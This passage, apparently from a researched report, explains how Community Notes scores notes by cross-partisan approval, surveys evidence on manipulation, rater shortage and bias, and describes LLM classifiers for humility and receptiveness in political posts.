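In this example, μ + *i_n* is the mean of the two camps' approval, not the minimum. This part of the model gives the sides equal weight, however many raters each has, but doesn't require both to agree, although people often describe Community Notes as requiring that. If one more of the ten right-wing raters had liked Note A, its score would have risen by 0.05, compared with about 0.006 for one more of the ninety on the left. This corrects for uneven turnout but also makes the side with fewer raters an attractive target for manipulation.

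Because the score is a mean, strong support on one side can make up for weak support on the other. Suppose Note C has 50 raters on each side, with 96% approval on the left and 44% on the right. Its mean is 0.70, so it beats Note B even though most right-wing raters did not find it helpful. Under the minimum rule, Note B would rank higher, with a score of 0.66 to Note C's 0.44.

The limit on the viewpoint factor partly makes up for this. The predicted ratings of two raters at +*c* and −*c* differ by 2*c* times the note's factor. With raters at ±1, a limit of 0.5 excludes only notes on which the camps differ by the full 100 points, so it would not exclude Note C. If the raters were at ±0.5, the limit would correspond to a gap of 50 points. Note C's gap is 52 points, so its factor would be 0.52 and X would not publish it. The limit is therefore stricter when the fitted model places raters closer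 together.

The penalties matter most when one side hasn't rated a note at all. Suppose 100 people on the left rate Note D, 90% of them favourably, and nobody on the right rates it. We can't tell from these ratings whether D is a good note or merely a left-wing one, because *i_n* and *f_n* appear only as a sum. Any split of that sum fits the ratings equally well, so the penalties determine the split. The total penalty is lowest when five sixths of the sum goes to the factor and one sixth to the intercept.

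The table sets μ at 0.20, an invented value, and applies X's penalties with the raters fixed at ±1.

| | Note A | Note B | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left: raters (helpful) | 90 (90%) | 50 (70%) | 50 (96%) | 100 (90%) |
| Right: raters (helpful) | 10 (10%) | 50 (66%) | 50 (44%) | 0 |
| Raw average | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Viewpoint factor | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
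| Passes both tests | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Note D has the highest raw average and the lowest intercept. The penalties hardly change the other three notes' intercepts, because ratings from both sides already show how much of the approval is due to viewpoint. The penalties protect less against one-sided approval when the approving raters are moderates. If D's hundred raters were at +0.5 instead of +1, its intercept would be 0.31, and it would approach 0.70 if they were near zero, where the model places raters who belong to neither side.

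### From the formula to a published note

The real system estimates raters' positions along with the model's other parameters, and fits the model at least twice. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, it first dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, fitted the model, and gave every note a provisional status. It then checked each rater's early ratings against those statuses. It counted only a note's first five ratings, and only if they were made within the note's first 48 hours, so that nobody could score well by copying a published result. It excluded raters who matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time, as well as people whose own notes had done badly. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings, and the system then fitted the model again on the rest.

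X has since added more stages, including separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports an August 2026 audit of X's code, which found that the rules for displaying notes publicly apply only to notes that call a post misleading. A note confirming that a post is accurate can't appear, however many people on both sides find it helpful. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the system for ordinary posts, because Community Notes uses diverse approval to choose among criticisms of posts, and X does not use it to decide which posts go to the top of the feed.

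Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested whether the model picked better notes than the supermajority rule had. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors, showing some a potentially misleading tweet alone and others the tweet with a note. Compared with people who saw the tweet alone, those who saw a note chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, and those who saw a note chosen by supermajority were 22% less likely. Democrats' helpfulness ratings were about 3 percentage points higher for the model's choices than for those of the simpler rules, and Republicans' were about 10 points higher.

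The researchers used that survey to choose among eight candidate algorithms, so chance may have inflated the winner's result. In a fresh survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, notes chosen by the model reduced agreement by 26%. The later survey also included notes that scored too low for public display, which may partly explain why the effect was smaller than in the earlier one. In a separate test on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who did not.

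The April survey also shows the effect of using the mean in a real case. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only close to half of Republicans did. That is much better than a note only one party likes, but the parties were still some way from agreeing. A rule based on the lower group's approval might have chosen different notes.

### The system in 2026

Wojcik and colleagues developed the model on ratings from 7,544 people. Andreou and Sirivianos later fitted it to X's public data from June 2026. After they dropped notes and raters with too little data, they had 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. The calculation took about three hours on a single graphics processor, so diverse approval can be used at this scale without much computing power.

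The basic formula still accounts for most of the decisions in X's longer pipeline. In an earlier fit by Andreou and Sirivianos, a randomly chosen published note had a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3% of the time. The figure was 88% when published notes were compared with all unpublished notes, including the many still waiting for ratings.

X publishes about 10% of the notes people write, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), and Andreou and Sirivianos found 10.85% in the 2026 data. The low rate is partly deliberate, because Wojcik and colleagues preferred to miss some good notes rather than publish bad ones. It also leaves many false claims unanswered. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it identified about the 2026 midterm elections had no note, as The Straits Times reports in *X Community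 Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

Other platforms have nevertheless adopted the approach. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, TikTok and Google's YouTube. In 2025 Meta replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes. In September 2026 it said it had begun testing them in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America.

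Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a rule close to X's, under which people who have disagreed in their past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. In its request for advice from the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, Meta refers to X's open-source code and explains that no fixed number of ratings is enough (Oversight Board, *Community Notes PAO Request*, 2025). The number needed depends on who the raters are and how many of those who usually disagree approve.

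### Predicting approval when nobody has rated

Many items get too few ratings to measure approval across opposed groups. On X, a note effectively needs about ten ratings before it can reach "helpful" status, and Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision have fewer than ten. The shortage would be worse for ordinary posts, since a feed has to rank many of them within minutes, before people on either side have reacted. When ratings are missing, a language model could estimate from a post's text how each group would rate it.

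Community Notes already uses such predictions, though not for the final decision. Since September 2025 it has allowed AI systems to propose notes. The largest of these systems, the Community Writer, drafts notes with versions of the language model Grok. Another customised version of Grok predicts whether raters would find each draft helpful, and further filters check the draft's sources and compare it with recent failures. Human contributors then rate the drafts that pass, and Community Notes applies the same formula to their ratings as it does for any other note.

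In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached "helpful" status, while using only 22% of all ratings. The number of helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers were introduced. Prediction saves raters' time. Because people still make the final decision, an overly optimistic prediction wastes some ratings but doesn't put a bad note in front of the public.

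A feed that ranked by predicted approval would have no such check. It would rely on an estimate made from the text instead of the responses of people who had read it, so the signal would resemble the output of a text classifier trained to recognise what each side likes. A human rater may follow a link and find that it doesn't support the claim. A model can do this only if it has tools to search and read sources, which X has given the Community Writer.

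Adding human raters also improves reliability much more than asking the same model again, because one person's careless rating tends to cancel out against other people's. The Community Writer takes five samples from its helpfulness predictor, which evens out random variation but can't remove a mistake about conservatives that all five share. Language models do make such mistakes about people's reasons, as they did over salt shakers in *Argument Collapse*.

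Rules based on the lower group's approval also have trouble with uncertain predictions. Suppose a model expects 60% of the left to like a post, but thinks approval on the right is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. The average prediction for the right is 60%, so the lower of the two predictions is also 60%. But the actual minimum will be 60% half the time and 30% the other half, which averages 45%. A system that uses only average predictions will therefore overrate posts whose reception on one side is hard to predict. To avoid this, it would have to calculate the minimum for each possible outcome and then average those minimums, weighted by their probability.

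A predictor that controls what people see also controls which ratings it can learn from. In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest source of candidates and submitted notes for 8,981 of them. Raters never saw its drafts for the other 88%, so their ratings can't show how many of those drafts both sides would have welcomed. A feed could measure how often its predictor wrongly gives low scores to posts both sides would welcome by showing a small random sample of low-scoring posts and collecting ratings on them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tried alternative rankings on people's actual feeds, including one named Diverse Approval.

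## Where cross-group approval goes wrong

Most of the evidence on how diverse approval fails comes from Community Notes, because X publishes the ratings and the scoring code. Outside researchers have refitted the scoring model, run it on simulated raters and compared its output with other people's judgments. Their results matter beyond fact-checking, since a feed that ranked posts by diverse approval would need the same kind of ratings and might well use the same model.

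### More than one kind of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the model's single axis of disagreement is enough by fitting versions with zero to three axes and measuring how well each predicted ratings they had held back. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. Adding a second axis reduced the error about a quarter as much as adding the first, and adding a third axis made almost no difference.

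They then fitted the two-axis version to 212.9 million ratings and looked at where different topics fell. Notes about immigration split left and right more than notes on any other topic, but they lie near the middle of the new axis. Notes about Ukraine and Covid vaccines lie farthest from the middle. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

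That label is an inference from the topics, since nobody asked the raters whom they trust, and part of the axis may reflect country or language. The evidence is better that raters differ consistently in some way besides left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from eight topics, and those positions predicted how the same people rated notes on two others, Covid and Ukraine. For both, adding a second axis improved the predictions more than adding the first had.

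One analysis took notes with at least 100 ratings and kept the fifth that split left and right least. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over trust, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

These withheld notes get low intercepts whether X's model has one axis or two, so adding a second axis wouldn't get them published under the current rule. Some may be withheld because they are less helpful.

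The extra axis can leave the score unchanged. Suppose 90% of raters who trust health agencies like a note about vaccine safety, 20% of those who don't trust them also like it, and each party is split evenly between the two groups. Approval is then 55% in both parties. With μ at 0.20 and no penalties, the note's intercept is 0.35, just below the 0.40 it needs. A two-axis model gives the same intercept, but also captures the division over trust.

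The extra axis would change the result if turnout were uneven. If 80% of the raters in each party trusted health agencies, approval would rise to 76% in both. The one-axis intercept would be 0.56, high enough to publish the note, while the two-axis model would correct for the turnout and keep the intercept at 0.35. Adding an axis could therefore block some notes that X now publishes and allow some that many distrustful raters had marked down.

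According to its documentation, X uses one axis to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as its data grow. With a second axis, it would have to decide whether to require approval across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more lenient. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

The right axes may also differ between countries. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared 13 countries and found that X's single axis partly followed people's attitudes towards elites, as well as left and right, in Japan and Brazil.

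### Too few raters

Raters rarely reject a note outright. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, up to March 2025, X had published 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading and labelled 2.8% unhelpful. The other 85.2% had no verdict.

Published notes also tend to arrive late. In early 2025, half of them appeared more than 15 hours after the post. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* cites a half-life of about six hours for reposts on X. If that rate held, about five sixths of a post's reposts would come within 15 hours. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours.

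Slow rating accounts for only part of the delay. Half of the notes that X published in early 2025 qualified within 4 hours and 47 minutes of submission, so a large part of the delay came before anyone wrote them. Many posts never get a note. Users can request one, but contributors proposed notes for only 12.5% of the posts with requests. Most posts with requests had just one, so many may not have needed a note.

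The shortage of raters is worst in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.33 million. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide. X had published 7.8% of Greek notes and 10.85% of all notes. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi, at 9.3%, remained below the worldwide rate.

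This suggests that the rule itself doesn't disadvantage most small languages, although the adjustment isn't perfect. Publication makes a note more visible and may bring it more ratings, so the number of ratings is partly a result of publication as well as a cause of it. The researchers also identified languages by script and accents, which groups much of the Spanish with Portuguese.

Low publication rates may also drive contributors away. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, but only 44% of those who started in late 2024. People whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. Meta's version may face the same problem, since it was publishing only about 6% of notes in 2025.

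Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting raters in the languages that lack them, and suggest that machine translation could let more people rate each note. They advise against lowering the publication threshold for small languages, because a small pool of raters is the easiest for a coordinated group to take over. AI writers don't ease the shortage of raters, because they only add notes.

### Biased raters

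Contributors' politics affects which notes they choose to write and rate. Observational studies summarised in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) found that contributors disproportionately flag posts from the other side and give higher ratings to notes by people on their own. The pattern is very clear for members of Congress. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on Republicans' posts fell on one side of the model's axis, and 94.6% of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

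The model is meant to correct for this bias. Truong and colleagues used simulations to test how well it does so, because nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes. They gave each simulated note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They generated ratings from those values, following the model's own assumptions, and ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings. A note counted as truly helpful if its true values met X's thresholds for publication.

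When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm made few errors. It left 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

The researchers then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X. The average note had about 92 ratings, and the average rater had rated less than 1% of the notes. The algorithm now failed to publish over 40% of helpful notes, although the paper also gives a range of 30–40% for its most favourable case. The figure exceeded 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful.

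"Unhelpful" here includes notes that narrowly missed the threshold. Without polarization or dishonest raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes a perfect algorithm would have chosen. In those conditions, the main harm from the algorithm's mistakes was that good notes went unpublished.

Truong and colleagues next added dishonest raters, who independently marked down any note that seemed helpful enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

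The breakdown happened because the filter excludes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. When dishonest raters were rare, the filter removed most of them. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they shifted the verdicts enough toward their own ratings that the filter stopped catching them.

X's live system has safeguards that Truong and colleagues don't describe simulating. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including detection of groups who rate the same notes together, a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip, and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings. The 12% figure therefore applies to the core model and its filter, and the live system may withstand more. On X, 12% of raters would be well over 100,000 people.

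That number is less reassuring than it sounds, because some raters have much more influence than others. The simulation chose its dishonest raters at random, so they were no busier than the honest ones. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of raters on X supply about 80% of the ratings. In its analysis of notes on posts by identifiably Democratic or Republican accounts, the busiest tenth of raters were more sharply divided by party than the rest.

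Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the busiest raters. Removing ten of about 1.3 million raters caused 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) to lose their published status. Another 7,768 notes were no longer labelled unhelpful.

This shows how much the system depends on a few people, but not that their bias decided the results. Removing someone also removes their ratings, so some notes may have disappeared only because they had too few ratings left. The experiment also let old notes change status, while X normally locks a note's status after 14 days, so the live system should be more stable than the rerun suggests.

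Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can rate, or giving very active raters less weight. They didn't test either remedy, and both would reduce the supply of ratings in a system that already has too few. Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging people to rate notes from all sides. In their simulations without dishonest raters, both kinds of error fell when raters favoured notes from the opposite side. But with dishonest raters present, the algorithm was generally hardest to disrupt when raters favoured neither side's notes.

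### Coordinated raters

Dishonest raters who agree on a target can also suppress one side's helpful notes. Truong and colleagues simulated a group that marked down only the helpful notes that leaned towards one side. When the group made up about 20% of raters, none of the helpful notes on that side appeared. Notes on the other side were unaffected, so anyone who checked only those would have thought the system was working normally. When honest raters were polarized or preferred one side's notes, a group as small as 5% of raters could sometimes suppress 90% of the notes it targeted.

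The filter also performed badly here. Even when it caught many of the coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

A platform could look for sudden drops in the share of one side's notes that it publishes. In the simulation, that share fell from about 20% to about 1% for the targeted notes. However, the platform would have to know which way each note leans, and the model's estimates of this can be inaccurate. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend checking those estimates against an outside source.

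Coordinated raters can also promote notes. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that a small number of ratings could push some low-quality notes over the publication threshold. X has since deployed mitigations.

### Agreement is not truth

Even with plenty of honest raters, diverse approval measures what people find helpful, and people on both sides can share a mistake. For example, many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, although controlled trials have generally found no such effect. Suppose a post says that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive, and a note wrongly disputes it. If left-wing and right-wing raters shared the parents' belief, both might like the note, and the model would give it a high intercept. No one could tell from the ratings alone that it differed from a note that both sides liked because it was right.

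Such errors seem to be uncommon among published notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research that found high agreement between the notes X publishes and the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. They also found that 21.3% of American notes citing a professional fact-check were published, much higher than the rate for notes in general. The rate was 26.9% for those written by right-leaning contributors. Raters who disagree politically seem to reward good evidence at least some of the time. Still, fact-checkers concentrate on disputed claims, so comparing notes with their verdicts may miss mistakes that almost nobody disputes.

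It is less clear that requiring diverse approval made notes better. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* compares 80 notes from before and 80 from after Twitter replaced its supermajority rule. Ten independent evaluators read each note with its post and judged whether it was helpful. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the increase was not statistically significant. A sample this small could miss a real improvement, and the evaluators judged helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as accuracy.

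There is better evidence for the opposite problem, in which the two sides won't agree on a true note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

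In all four countries, election notes were less likely to appear. X published 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, which people of any party have reason to dislike. These figures don't show that the unpublished election notes were accurate, and some were probably partisan complaints that X was right to withhold. But the rule can't distinguish an accurate note from a partisan one when the same side rejects both.

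A false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, had received none of 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because raters couldn't agree on facts that anyone could verify, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti regard under-moderation of this kind as a consequence of the design. X's thresholds and penalties determine how much disagreement it tolerates, but a more tolerant setting would also let through more one-sided notes. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) raised a similar concern about Meta's plans. It found that notes are widely trusted across the political spectrum, but that the features behind this trust also make the system less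 effective on polarizing topics.

Professional fact-checkers could cover some of the disputed claims on which raters won't agree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest using them alongside notes, which they say was X's original intention. But *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* cites a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans considered fact-checkers biased, with Republicans much more likely to say so. Adding them would therefore risk losing some of the trust that notes have gained.

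If a feed ranked posts by diverse approval, an accurate report on election fraud claims could rank below a pleasant post that nobody minded. That may be acceptable if the aim is to reduce hostility, but not if it is to inform people.

### Pressure to agree with the result

Agreement is also weaker evidence if raters try to predict the verdict instead of giving their own opinion. Community Notes has rewarded agreement with the verdict since September 2022, when it introduced a score called rating impact. As *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains, the score rises when a person's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a score of 5 before they can write notes.

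Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that this had changed how people rate. They reconstructed raters' positions before and after October 1, 2022, and compared the side of the axis with more raters to the side with fewer. The smaller side's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members moved closer to the centre on average.

Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after that date, the correlation between how well a note matched a person's viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. For raters on the smaller side, the share of ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

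Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which each person reports a compromise between their own judgment, *r*, and the verdict they expect, *m*:

$$a=\rho r+(1-\rho)m$$

The weight ρ is 1 for someone who reports only their own judgment. The model assumes that ρ is lower on controversial notes, where raters have more reason to worry about being on the losing side. Suppose someone's honest rating is 0.2, they expect a verdict of 0.9, and ρ is 0.5. They would report 0.55, close to "somewhat helpful", even though they think the note is poor. If enough people did this, the ratings would show agreement across the divide that didn't exist.

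The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Elon Musk bought Twitter less than four weeks after the October 1 cutoff, which may have changed the posts people saw and how they rated notes. Newcomers can't explain the lower correlation, because the analysis followed the same 1,202 people, but a change in what those people were rating could have caused it.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* offers a more hopeful interpretation of a similar trend. It found that raters had already become less divided into two camps in the months after Twitter adopted diverse approval in early 2022, including those who were active both before and after the change. The paper suggests that contributors may have learned to look past their usual loyalties when judging notes. They don't seem to have become friendlier in general, since the share of negative interactions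 between contributors rose from 32% to 39%.

A contributor who has become fairer and one who has started guessing the verdict may give the same ratings, so a platform can't tell them apart from ratings alone. It could ask some contributors for private ratings that don't affect their scores, then compare those with their public ones.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead of agreement. Their method fits the usual model and measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions. It weights each rater by one divided by the square of that typical error, so a rater with an error of 0.2 gets four times the weight of one with an error of 0.4. Someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep their influence if they do so predictably. On past data, the method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%.

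However, predictable raters aren't necessarily accurate. Someone who approves every note from their own side and rejects every note from the other is easy to predict, so the method could give them a high weight. The viewpoint factor would offset some of this bias, but the improved predictions don't show whether the method would select truer notes. The test also used ratings that people gave while X was rewarding agreement, so it can't show whether they would rate more honestly under the new rule.

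## Scoring the text of a post

A platform can't measure diverse approval until people have rated a post, but a text classifier can score a post as soon as the author publishes it because it needs only the words. No coordinated group can vote that score up or down. The score depends on the people who define the quality being scored and label the examples, and on how well the model copies their judgement.

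Building a classifier usually starts with a codebook, which defines the quality to be scored and lists its signs. People use the codebook to label a sample of posts, and researchers check how closely their labels agree. The researchers then train or instruct a model to label new posts the same way. D'Alonzo and colleagues followed these steps to classify humility in political discussions on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, and they reported what went wrong in unusual detail.

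### A codebook for humility

The team began with a codebook that other researchers had written for online conversations about religion. They cut labels that didn't suit politics, such as "embraces mystery", and added "polarizing or tribalistic language" and "overinflated expertise" as signs of arrogance. They applied the new codebook to 350 posts from eight political subreddits, then dropped five labels that rarely occurred, leaving seven. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of how well the annotators agreed.

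| Label | Sign of | Posts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges personal beliefs | Humility | 54 | 0.87 |
| Seeks out new information | Humility | 18 | 0.91 |
| Engages respectfully with diverse perspectives | Humility | 11 | 0.38 |
| Recognizes limitations in own knowledge or beliefs | Humility | 8 | 1.00 |
| Condescending attitude | Arrogance | 23 | 0.36 |
| Polarizing or tribalistic language | Arrogance | 21 | 0.67 |
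| Close-minded absolutism | Arrogance | 16 | 0.22 |

One of the dropped labels was "reconsiders beliefs when presented with new evidence". A post in which someone changes their mind is probably the best evidence of humility a classifier could find, but such posts were too rare to study.

The team then classified each post as humble if it had more humble labels than arrogant ones, arrogant if it had more arrogant labels, and neutral if it had no labels. They split the few tied posts into parts, which brought the total to 359, of which 75 were humble, 55 arrogant and 229 neutral.

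Under the majority rule, a post could count as humble even if it contained an arrogant statement. In the earlier example about voter ID, Post A's author admitted a gap in knowledge and asked for corrections, which would earn at least two humble labels. The accusation that supporters want to stop others from voting might earn one arrogant label. Post A would therefore count as humble, as would a post that made the same admissions without accusing anyone.

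"Acknowledges personal beliefs" was by far the most common sign of humility, and it covers any opinion stated in the first person without contempt. Posts labelled humble in this dataset are therefore usually civil statements of opinion. Authors recognised a limit in their own knowledge, which is the core of the philosophers' definition, in only eight posts.

### How well the annotators agreed

Three students did the labelling, with two of them assigned to each post. Counting how often two people agree would flatter them, because most labels are rare and two people who almost never use a label will agree on nearly every post. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

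$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of posts on which the two annotators agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators read 100 posts and each applies "close-minded absolutism" to ten of them, but only three of those posts are the same. They agree on those three and on the 83 that neither labelled, so their raw agreement, *p_o*, is 0.86. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is what the students scored on this label. If the annotators had picked nine of the same posts, raw agreement would have risen only to 0.98, but kappa would have risen to 0.89.

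The students labelled posts in phases and discussed their disagreements after each phase. Discussion greatly improved agreement on "seeks out new information", where kappa rose from 0 in the first phase to 0.91 in the third, but it barely helped with "close-minded absolutism", which went from 0.20 to 0.22. Annotators can learn to recognise a sincere question, but whether a strong statement is close-minded depends partly on whether the reader thinks the confidence is justified, and a sharper definition may not settle that. The perfect score for recognising limitations is weaker evidence than it seems, because a phase covered at most 100 posts and would have included only two or three examples.

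The average kappa across the seven labels was 0.63, which D'Alonzo and colleagues describe as moderate. All three annotators then reviewed every post together and agreed on a final set of labels. The team argues that this review limited the harm the low kappas could cause later, but three other annotators might have agreed on different labels.

### From labels to a classifier

The team gave the definitions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and asked it to label each post as humble, arrogant or neutral. They left out example posts because the model relied on them too heavily. They also built a second classifier from the scores of Perspective API, a free Google service that rates text for qualities such as insult and curiosity.

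To compare the two, they used F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of posts labelled humble by the classifier that people had also labelled humble. Recall is the share of the humble posts that the classifier finds. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4.1's results correspond to labelling about 58 posts humble, of which about 44 were among the 75 humble posts. Precision is 44/58, or 0.76, recall is 44/75, or 0.59, and F1 is 0.66. A classifier that called every post humble would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.21, so its F1 would be 0.35.

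| Classifier | Humble | Neutral | Arrogant | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Perspective scores | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Random guessing | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Always "neutral" | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.47 |

The weighted average counts each class in proportion to its size, so it mostly reflects the neutral posts. The two real classifiers score similarly on it, although GPT-4.1 was far better at recognising arrogance.

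The model labeled about 40% of humble posts and about 40% of arrogant ones as neutral. Its instruction to choose "neutral" when in doubt encouraged this. It almost never confused humble posts with arrogant ones. These errors are fairly mild for a feed, since a humble post labeled neutral loses a boost but isn't demoted. D'Alonzo and colleagues expect some of the errors to cancel out when they average a user's posts, but a feed that ranks each post by its own score doesn't get that benefit.

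False alarms could be a bigger problem than the F1 suggests. GPT-4.1 wrongly labelled about 14 of the other 284 posts humble, or 5%. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 posts in a general feed are humble. At the same error rates, the model would find about 30 of them and wrongly label 47 others, so a recommender that boosted the posts labelled humble would mostly boost posts that are not.

The 0.74 is probably a little high even for Reddit, because the team tried many combinations of prompt and model and judged them on the same posts it used for the final score. A newer model might do better, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is several generations old. The labelled posts are public, so testing a current model on them would cost little. But a better model can only match the labels more closely, and the labels are a weak standard where people agree as little as they did on absolutism.

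### Humble and arrogant forums

D'Alonzo and colleagues used the classifier to compare how humbly people write in ten political subreddits. They scored comments from March and April 2024 on their scale from −1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble). The averages ranged from 0.188 for r/Anarchism to −0.172 for r/Republican. The team called the four subreddits with positive averages humble and the six with negative averages arrogant.

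The 3,640 people who commented in both kinds of subreddit in May scored 0.08 higher, on average, in the humble ones. Among the more active half of these users, the odds of a humbler label were 46% higher in a humble subreddit, even after the researchers accounted for the author, the topic and the previous five comments in the thread.

Some forums in different groups had nearly the same score. r/PoliticalDiscussion counted as humble with an average of 0.012, while r/Libertarian counted as arrogant with −0.001. People may also go to different forums in different moods, which would produce the same pattern even if the forums didn't change anyone's behaviour, although a randomised trial by the same team also found that surroundings matter. A forum where most people agree may give them fewer reasons to express contempt, which might be why r/Anarchism and r/socialism scored so well.

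Still, the difference could mislead any platform that scores authors, because someone's average would depend partly on where they post. A person who spends their time arguing in hostile forums could look more arrogant than an equally humble person who avoids them.

### The wording of receptive disagreement

Psychologists have been measuring a related quality for longer: conversational receptiveness, or the use of language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Mike Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues identified wording that makes people seem receptive in 2020. Receptive writers hedge their claims, stress points of agreement, acknowledge the other person's perspective and phrase things positively.

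For example, "You're wrong, rent control never works" has none of these markers. "I agree that rents are too high, and I can see why a cap appeals to you, but I think it tends to reduce building" has most of them. Both writers oppose rent control. Earlier studies have linked receptive wording to greater persuasiveness, less escalation and more willingness to work with the person on the other side.

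The original measure counts words and phrases, so anyone can see why a text got its score. Isley and colleagues instead had GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, rate each text for the markers. They set the weight of each marker using 2,860 texts that people had already rated for receptiveness. The new scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for the best existing software based on word counts. Squaring these correlations shows that the new scores account for about 23% of the variation in human ratings, and the software's scores for about 12%. The new scores still leave more than three quarters of the variation unexplained, though some of that is presumably disagreement among the human raters.

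The researchers also showed that a comment's wording can easily be made more receptive without changing its message. They had a language model rewrite Reddit comments that told someone they had behaved badly. Receptiveness rose by 1.5 standard deviations, and 97.9% of the comments kept the same verdict. In a separate experiment, 200 participants compared original replies with receptive rewrites, and rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale.

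A feed could therefore reward receptiveness without penalising firm disagreement. But rewriting the comments also raised their scores on measures of social sycophancy, which AI researchers use to detect models that flatter their users. Validation, positivity and indirectness all count as signs of sycophancy on those measures. A platform that tried to promote receptive posts and demote flattering ones could end up rewarding and penalising the same wording.

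### Jigsaw's bridging attributes

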